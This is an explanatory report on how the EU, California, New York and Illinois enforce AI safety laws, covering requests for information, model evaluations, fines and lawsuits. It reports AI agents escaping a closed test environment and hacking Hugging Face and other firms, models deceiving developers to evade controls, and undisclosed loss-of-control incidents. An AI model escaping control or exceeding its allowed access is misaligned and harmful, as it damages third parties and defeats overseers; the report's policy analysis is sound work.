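# Enforcing AI Safety Law: Inspections, Recertification and the Reporting of Compliance Failures

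## What enforcing an AI safety law involves

AI safety laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to look for severe dangers in those models, reduce the dangers they find, and report truthfully on both to governments and the public. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one. Public authorities enforce these laws by checking whether companies obey them and correcting any failures. Such enforcement is very new. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, could not fine a model developer before 2 August 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws do not apply until 1 January 2027.

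A developer, which EU law calls a "provider", is a company that builds an AI model and makes it available to others. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models, and legislators usually define the category by the computing power used in training. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The threshold for the EU's category, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, according to the online summary *EU AI Act*. The Commission can also place a model in the category because of its capabilities or impact, under the rules in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*.

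### What developers have to do

The American laws centre on the safety framework, a developer's published account of how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it does to limit them. California's law, SB 53, came first, and the other two states' laws share much of its wording. The text of SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to cover ten topics in its framework. These include the capability thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could be dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the protection of model weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), and the risks of using a model inside the company.

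The developer must then comply with what it has published. California's lawmakers left each company to decide, and put in writing, which tests it will run and how much danger is too much. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists the four failures that carry a penalty: not publishing or sending a required document, making a false or misleading statement about the risks or their management, not reporting an incident, and not complying with one's own framework. This gives developers an incentive to promise little, because they can be penalized for breaking their own commitments.

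European law puts more of the duty in the statute itself. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. They may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Most of the large companies have signed the current code, though Meta had not as of July, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A company that does not follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

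Developers have few record-keeping duties. Article 55 requires them to document their adversarial testing and serious incidents. SB 53 sets one explicit retention period, which requires a developer that redacts part of a published document to keep the full version for five years. It has no separate rule for the raw logs of safety tests.

With each new or substantially modified model, a large developer in California must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

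### Severe harm and "ethics" duties

AI legislation covers much more than safety. Many laws impose what people loosely call ethics duties, such as not discriminating and being open with users about what they are dealing with. Most state AI laws are of this kind, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out, whereas New York's RAISE Act addresses catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act covers both. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* describes the user-facing rules that began on 2 August 2026: chatbots must identify themselves as automated, deepfakes must be labelled, and machine-made content must carry marks that software can detect.

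The severe-harm duties concern much larger events. In California, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use the same definition. The boundary is less clear in Europe, because the Commission counts harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as systemic risks, alongside weapons and loss of control. The enforcement questions from here on are mainly about severe harm.

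### The four laws

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), though some of the state's own reporting duties start a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

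The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes beyond California's law by requiring a large developer to file a statement of its identity, owners and contact persons before it may develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to pay a share of the cost of supervision. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state's Senate passed, requires the same. It also requires a yearly audit by an outside private body against a stated standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the audit as the most significant difference among the three states.

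In Europe, developers' duties applied for a year before the European Commission had the power to enforce them. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* presents that year as time for both sides to prepare.

| Law | Who must comply | Who enforces | When it takes effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules on models) | Developers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models with systemic risk | The AI Office, a part of the European Commission | Duties: 2 August 2025. Enforcement powers: 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
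| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heavier duties start at revenue above $500 million | The attorney general sues; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | 1 January 2026 | National Law Review |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | An office in the Department of Financial Services supervises; the attorney general sues | 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
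| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | The attorney general sues; the state's emergency management agency receives reports | Disclosure statements: 1 January 2027. Framework and yearly audit: 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |

### The chain of enforcement

To enforce any of these duties, an authority has to learn of a possible breach, obtain evidence, prove the breach, order a correction, punish the developer, and check that the developer made the correction. A failure at any of these steps can leave the breach uncorrected.

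An invented developer, Larkfield, has revenue well above $500 million. In its safety framework, it promises that specialists will test every new model before release to see whether it can break into computer networks unaided. With the release date close and the specialists busy, Larkfield releases a model without the test. In its published report, the company nonetheless states that it carried out the assessments in its framework. Larkfield has potentially breached SB 53 twice, by skipping the test and by making a misleading statement.

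Nobody outside Larkfield can see that a test did not happen, because the model behaves exactly as it would have otherwise. Enforcement therefore depends on someone reporting the missed test. An employee might do so, and SB 53 protects staff responsible for these risks when they do. In Europe, a company that builds products on the model might also complain through the route in the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*, though it would need a reason to suspect something.

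Suppose an employee does. The authority now needs test records, release approvals and internal messages, all of which Larkfield holds. It can make a formal demand for documents or answers, which EU law calls a request for information. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The American counterpart is a subpoena, such as the one California's attorney general served on OpenAI in late September, described in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). An authority with the right powers can also carry out an inspection, in which it examines a developer's records, premises, staff or models itself, though none of these powers helps much if Larkfield kept no logs.

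The files may not be enough to prove a violation. Larkfield's lawyers may argue that the framework promised the test for a "new model" and that this release was only an update to an old one. Whether that argument succeeds depends on wording that Larkfield itself wrote. The company can also defend its published report by claiming that whoever drafted it believed in good faith that the test had taken place.

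If the authority wins, the useful correction is to make Larkfield run the test, and perhaps hold the model back until the results are in. The AI Office may demand such measures. The penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines, so a court applying it could fine Larkfield while the untested model stayed on sale, unless the attorney general obtained an order under another law. The fine may be too small to matter compared with the revenue from an early release. A company below the $500 million line must still publish a basic report on each frontier model and report incidents, but it faces no fine for failing to do so, because the penalty clauses for those duties in all three states cover only large developers.

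The last step is to check Larkfield's letter saying that it has now run the test. Officials who accept the letter without checking do not know which version of the model the specialists tested or how hard they tried to make it misbehave.

Much of this can also happen informally. The AI Office calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with developers a first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. A conversation might well be the quickest way to get Larkfield's test done, but it would work only if somebody at the company mentioned that the test was missing.

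### Compliance failures and incidents

A compliance failure is a breach of a legal duty, whether or not anyone is harmed. An incident is an event involving a model, which the developer must report if it is serious enough. EU law calls a reportable incident a "serious incident", and California law calls it a "critical safety incident". California's term covers four things: tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk.

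Larkfield's skipped test is a compliance failure without an incident. A developer that ran every test it promised, but had its model weights stolen and reported the theft on time, would have had an incident without breaking any of these rules.

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. OpenAI described the attack as an unprecedented security incident, but that does not settle whether the company broke a law, which authorities are still trying to establish. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, while lawyers disputed whether the AI Act covered such events at all.

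The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a suit alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The caption of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, both far older than any AI safety law. On a plain reading of SB 53, an intrusion that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage counts as a critical safety incident only if the model also deceived its developer in the way the law's fourth category of incident describes. An event can therefore be alarming enough for a state to sue and still possibly fall outside the duty to report.

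Incident reports are a poor way for an authority to find compliance failures. They capture accidents, including those that were nobody's fault, but miss violations that have not yet hurt anyone, such as a skipped test.

### Why AI developers are hard to police

A pollution inspector can sample the water downstream of a factory, but the comparable evidence about an AI model, such as its training records, test results and versions used only by staff, is on the developer's own computers. Before any of these four laws existed, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that regulators would need registration and reporting rules just to see what developers were doing, because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and are hard to detect. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, likewise regards the power to demand information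 as the foundation of the European system.

The Hugging Face attack adds a complication, because a company may hold evidence without knowing what it contains. OpenAI maintains that it learned of its loss of control days later, from the victim. The California Department of Justice alleges that there had been signs for weeks, which the company ignored or missed. If that is right, an investigator with full access would have had to find signs in OpenAI's systems that its own staff had not acted on.

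Models also change as developers retrain them, adjust them and connect them to new tools, and a test result describes only the version tested. Anderljung and colleagues therefore recommended repeating the risk assessment whenever significant new information about a released model emerges. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

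Enforcement also faces a shortage of people who can do the work. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph says independent experts qualified to evaluate frontier models are even scarcer, and cites Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

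These numbers would be far too low for an agency with thousands of firms to visit, but very few companies build frontier models. Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI argued to Soares that the office should concentrate its enforcement staff, about 35 people by her count, on the developers of the most capable models. That seems sensible, but the office has other work, and a package of amendments to the AI Act was set to give it more. As Christoph described the proposal in May, the office would also supervise AI systems that developers build on their own models, and AI inside the largest online platforms.

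## How the European Commission investigates model developers

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models itself, mainly through the AI Office. Christoph contrasts this with the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce unevenly. Articles 90 to 94 of the Act cover investigation and correction, and Article 101 covers fines. The powers become progressively more intrusive, but the Commission does not have to use all of them. It can also investigate before it opens a formal case.

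*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out much of the procedural detail. Some models are not yet subject to enforcement. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to make models comply if they put them on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

### Informal talks

The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, which cover how a developer assesses and limits the risks of its models. The dialogues began in August 2025, and the European Commission expected them to continue or intensify once the office had its formal powers.

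The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue", which the office may hold before it demands documents, access to a model or corrective measures. Unlike the informal talks, this dialogue has legal consequences written into the rules. An invitation to one restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine, and the Commission can make binding any promises the developer offers about systemic risk. A developer that gave a misleading answer in the informal talks would probably not face a fine for the answer alone, because the Act ties that penalty to formal requests.

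### Alerts from the scientific panel (Article 90)

The Commission can also act on a warning from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its rules, published on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, require members to be independent of every AI developer.

Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but a warning that a model poses such a risk gives it a ground for testing the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its work.

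### Requests for information (Article 91)

The Commission may demand the documents that the Act requires developers to draw up, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under *Article 91* of the Act, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains fully responsible for what they send.

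"Any additional information" can cover a lot of material. The law firm Orrick (2024) notes that the Commission has a similar power in competition cases, where it can mean hundreds of thousands of documents. Officials in those cases especially value drafts as evidence of what a company intended. Drafts could matter as much in an AI case, since an early version of a risk assessment might record a danger that the company plays down in the published version.

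A developer breaks the law if it refuses to answer the Commission's questions, gives misleading answers, or refuses access to a model. The Commission can fine the developer for any of these, even if the model turns out to be safe, as long as it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

This could make some cases much easier to prove. Larkfield, the invented developer that skipped a promised test, might argue for years about whether Article 55 required the test. But if it had told the Commission in a formal reply that it ran the test, officials would need to show only that the statement was false and that the company was at least careless in making it.

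According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a developer doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a new one, after which the company risks a fine.

### Evaluating the model (Article 92)

The AI Office can also examine the model itself. Article 92 of the AI Act allows this when documents have not been enough to assess compliance, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent.

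The July regulation allows the Commission to request access to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission must issue a decision specifying what it wants and by when. It may also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which would make it harder for the company to work out what the evaluators are looking for.

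The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, so someone who worked for a developer six months ago could still be appointed. Few people can evaluate frontier models, and a ban might have left the Commission with almost nobody to appoint. Developers can object to an expert in writing.

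### Questioning staff

As enforcement began, some news reports said the Commission also has the power to question company staff. They include JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) and McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026), which says the Commission reserves the right to interview staff during investigations.

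Neither the Commission's procedural rules nor Articles 91 and 92 mention interviewing staff. The articles provide for a company's authorised representatives or lawyers to supply the answers, and they give officials no right to enter a developer's offices. In competition cases, by contrast, the Commission can take statements, enter premises and seize documents, as Orrick describes. The news reports may refer to the AI Office's separate role, under other parts of the Act, in supervising finished products such as chatbots.

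These articles appear to give officials no way to compel an individual to answer questions. Officials can presumably still invite an engineer to talk, and they can ask the company in writing what its engineers knew. This makes people who volunteer information more important, and the AI Office has opened a confidential reporting tool for people who work with developers.

### Corrections, rights and fines (Articles 93, 94 and 101)

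Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request.

A developer can avoid such a request by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle without a formal finding that they broke the law. A settlement may fix the problem sooner, but other developers learn less from it about what the law requires.

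When a risk of serious damage makes a case urgent, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can base these measures on an initial finding that the developer appears to have broken the Act.

Article 94, listed under procedural rights in Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5*, gives developers the protections of the EU's general law on product checks. The Commission must give reasons for a decision and explain how to appeal. Before deciding, it must also give the developer at least ten working days to comment, unless the matter is too urgent.

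The procedure for fines adds further safeguards:

- The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which may run to 50 pages plus annexes.
- The developer may then see the documents those findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can see more of the file under confidentiality terms.
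- The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the clock, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Under *Article 101*, the court may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What the Commission has done so far

Published accounts give different dates for the first requests, largely because the Commission has sent several rounds. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers before the EU authorities, gives the date as 24 August. On 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which is consistent with Mätzler's date.

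The Commission sent questions about safety to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they handled outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored use after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them for months.

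Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. It approached developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) applies the figure of more than 30 to all the requests, but Euractiv's account suggests that fewer companies faced safety questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) did not report the story until 1 September, which may be why some accounts give a later date.

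The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents came in October, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). They concerned the Hugging Face attack and tests in which Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the investigation on 14 October. According to Constantin's account of that report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. Virkkunen has not named the companies that received the August requests, so either company might also have received one then.

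The Commission asked both companies more questions in November, according to a report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. As of 6 December it had not opened any. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would show that the Commission was considering a fine, but it would not give the Commission new investigative powers, because it may use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 before proceedings open.

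### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic face a serious legal obstacle. The breaches happened while the companies were testing their models, and the AI Act exempts much of what happens before a model goes on the market.

*Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024) quotes two of the Act's passages on research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) more broadly exempts research, testing and development activity before a model's release.

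The developers' best argument is that Article 55 does not cover their situation. It applies to providers of general-purpose models, and an unreleased model under test falls outside the definition of one. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains that the development exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI ran its test inside a closed environment, and the agents escaped. A company can reasonably argue that an escape does not turn a laboratory test into a planned trial in the real world.

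The Commission's best argument rests on Article 55, which requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. If everything before release were exempt, the reference to development would have little effect. Bloomberg's sources suggested, along similar lines, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

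The timing of the duties supports this reading. In her July *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen said that developers must evaluate advanced models and assess their safeguards before putting them on the EU market. Developers can do that only during the period the exemption is supposed to cover. Recital 97 also preserves the duty to comply once a model goes on the market. If a developer released a model that had earlier escaped from a test, the Commission could ask whether the developer had taken the escape seriously in its risk assessment.

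Much may therefore depend on which models were involved and when the companies released them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) identifies one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship. The exemption would be much weaker for any model that was already on sale in the EU when the test took place. The developers seem to have the stronger argument for a model that was never released, because Article 2(8) explicitly mentions testing and a court may hesitate to read a general duty as overriding that exemption.

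Release can end the protection even for people who aren't selling anything. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics may become liable under the Act when they publish their work on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face alongside a scientific paper. The Act's wording may cover those researchers but not a large company whose unreleased model had broken into other firms' computers. That would be an odd result, and only the Court of Justice can settle whether the Act produces it.

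### How many people do this work

The published staff figures for the AI Office differ, but mostly by small amounts. Soares reported 145 staff, 38 of them in the safety team. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit. Virkkunen added that most of the office's safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan puts the unit that evaluates models at 36. Ordinary turnover or different counting dates could explain a range of 36 to just over 40.

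Touzet's lower count of enforcement staff may cover only the regulation and compliance team. Adding the safety team gives 72 people, though some may not work on investigations.

In a larger discrepancy, McNeil reported on 31 July that the EU was adding 38 people to the office to begin monitoring AI companies, but these appear to be posts that the Commission had only proposed. They are separate from the 38 people already in the safety team. McNeil's report therefore does not establish that the office had grown by a quarter when enforcement began.

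The Commission will probably need outside help for any demanding evaluation. Virkkunen announced a call to expand the Commission's capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity, but the aim was to have the added capacity running only by 2027.

### Whether dialogue is too soft

Critics argue that the AI Office's preference for talking leaves too much to companies' goodwill. They could point to last spring, before the office's formal powers began. In May, Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had offered access to a new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet covered access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that EU regulators depended on companies volunteering. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission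 spokesman replied that the office would make sure to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model if needed once its powers began.

The case for dialogue is that companies share information sooner when they are not preparing for a legal fight. There is some evidence for this. Officials said in Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. Officials could not have obtained that information through a formal request, because they would not have known what to ask about. But the companies may have had other reasons to come forward, including their legal duty to report serious incidents and the approaching August deadline.

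Dialogue has been less effective at producing evidence. The AI Office judged the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, so it had to make formal requests in October. The formal requests have also been slow, and the Commission was still assessing replies more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face. A sensible approach would be to use informal talks to learn of problems early and to send a formal request as soon as a specific breach seems possible, because a misleading answer carries a penalty only if the request was formal.

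The advocacy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain want the Commission to follow its information requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. In an open letter, which Uuk summarizes, they also argue that the EU needs the means to check what developers declare, such as their computing power and test results. This may be the stronger point, because a formal request still produces only the developer's own account.

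The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that opening proceedings can improve compliance before any fine is imposed. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases against X, TikTok, Meta and others without fining any of them in the first year, yet platforms began to take compliance more seriously. The team that handled those cases was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition law.

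## How American states and federal agencies enforce AI safety duties

In California and Illinois, the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, has to sue a developer and convince a judge before the developer owes anything. The European Commission can fine a developer without going to court first.

This tends to give developers more time. A company can normally continue the disputed conduct until the court rules, unless the judge grants a temporary order, and a contested case may last for years. But once a case is under way, each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. California's lawyers could therefore make an OpenAI engineer testify, which the AI Office seems unable to do.

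### What California has to prove under SB 53

Some of SB 53's four punishable failures would be much easier to prove than others:

- **Not publishing or sending a required document.** This is the simplest case, because anyone can see that a framework is missing. The statute refers to a "compliant document", so a framework that left out one of the ten required topics might count too.
- **Making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance.** The state has to show what the company said and why it was materially wrong. The company can reply that the statement was reasonable and that it made it in good faith.
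- **Not reporting a critical safety incident.** The state has to show that the event met the law's definition, which leaves out many alarming events.
- **Not complying with the company's own framework.** The state has to establish what the framework promised and what the company did instead.

SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue for these penalties, according to the text reproduced by Public.Law. Because rival developers, cities and injured users cannot sue for them, a breach goes unpunished under the law if the attorney general lacks the staff to pursue it or chooses not to.

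California's attorney general does not appear to have filed any case for SB 53 penalties in the law's first eleven months, although the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has alleged that OpenAI broke its own framework. The law's narrow reach may be one reason. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, and limited some incident categories to events that actually cause harm.

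The limit on incidents became important after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it.

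In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If any of those policies also appeared in OpenAI's published framework, the state could argue that the company had committed the fourth failure, even if the attack falls outside the incident definition.

### The incentive to promise less

Punishing a company for breaking its own framework makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, promises in its framework that five outside specialists will spend two weeks trying to make each new model break into a network. To prove a violation, the state's lawyers would only need to compare that promise with the test records. If Larkfield had instead promised "appropriate" cybersecurity testing, the state would need experts to explain what was appropriate, and Larkfield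 would hire its own experts to dispute their account.

Larkfield can also weaken a promise it has already made. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a large developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a short reason, within 30 days. It does not need approval for the change. Larkfield could argue that, on a literal reading, it may drop the two-week test on Monday, release the model on Tuesday, and publish its new framework and the reason for the change three weeks later, though a judge might object.

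A developer can weaken its framework only to a point. The framework must still cover all ten topics, and the state could argue that a document too vague to describe the company's danger thresholds does not comply. Customers and employees also read these documents. The penalty is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, so avoiding it is a fairly weak reason to water down a safety policy.

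In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited the decision in a November statement calling the company unsafe, which The Next Web covered in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

Competition seems to explain Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge better than state enforcement does, although the timing fits the theory that developers cut back promises once a state can enforce them. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The pledge was also in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company treats as voluntary and keeps separate from the compliance framework it wrote for SB 53, so dropping it would have done little to reduce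 the company's exposure to SB 53 penalties.

The case still shows a weakness in the law. If the pledge had been in the compliance framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic only to publish the change and a reason for it. A developer can also put its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and the ones that are easier to keep in the document that the state can enforce. If competition leads developers to weaken their promises, a minimum standard for all of them would probably help more than heavier penalties for breaking individual promises.

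### New York's supervising office

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It therefore gives developers much the same incentive to promise little. The main difference is that New York also assigns a standing office to supervise them.

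The Department of Financial Services, which will house the office, already enforces a cybersecurity regulation, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The office's staff will therefore have colleagues who are used to checking companies' technical controls.

Large developers must register with the office by filing a statement, so officials will know who owns each developer and whom to call when something goes wrong. The state has already opened registration, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

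The office will also receive reports of critical safety incidents, and Morrison Foerster says it must accept them from the public as well as from developers. That could have helped in July, when OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim. Under New York's system, a company in Hugging Face's position could report an attack directly to the state.

The law firm Davis Polk says that the office will itself enforce certain provisions of the RAISE Act, while the attorney general sues developers in court. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the office can also write rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Kathy Hochul complained when she signed the original bill that it imposed broad obligations without enough specificity. The office could now supply some of that detail. If its authority extends that far, it could specify how precisely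 a framework must describe a test, which would make vague promises harder to defend. Its rules may also determine whether it can demand material beyond the required filings, such as raw test results.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Consumer protection laws cover false claims about almost any product. They can apply to a safety promise wherever a company makes it, including in a blog post or a voluntary policy that SB 53 might not cover.

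California relied on one of these laws, the Unfair Competition Law, when it sued OpenAI on 16 November. The law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove fraud under it, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone.

OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This gap is part of the state's evidence and supports the claim that OpenAI misled people about how well it controlled its experiments. OpenAI could answer that many of the undisclosed incidents were trivial, or that it never claimed its public list was complete.

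The state also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, meaning a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by a whole community. California courts have applied this to companies that promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and made them pay to remove the hazard. Unlike the lead paint, which was still on people's walls, the Hugging Face attack is over, and Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data. The state therefore has to rely heavily on the danger of future attacks, and it argues that any product or service that uses the internet could be at risk.

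California wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the danger. It also seeks $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two defendants, restitution, and any profits from the violations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The orders could affect OpenAI far more, especially if they dictated how it tests its models.

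The Unfair Competition Law could also provide the court orders that SB 53 does not. Because it covers "unlawful" practices, plaintiffs can often use it to sue over breaches of other statutes. The attorney general might therefore be able to prove that a developer broke SB 53 and then obtain an order under the older law requiring the developer to run a test it had omitted.

The case also shows how little a subpoena may produce. According to the state's complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The company disclosed the figure of more than 80 incidents, but the state says it refused to give details of all of them.

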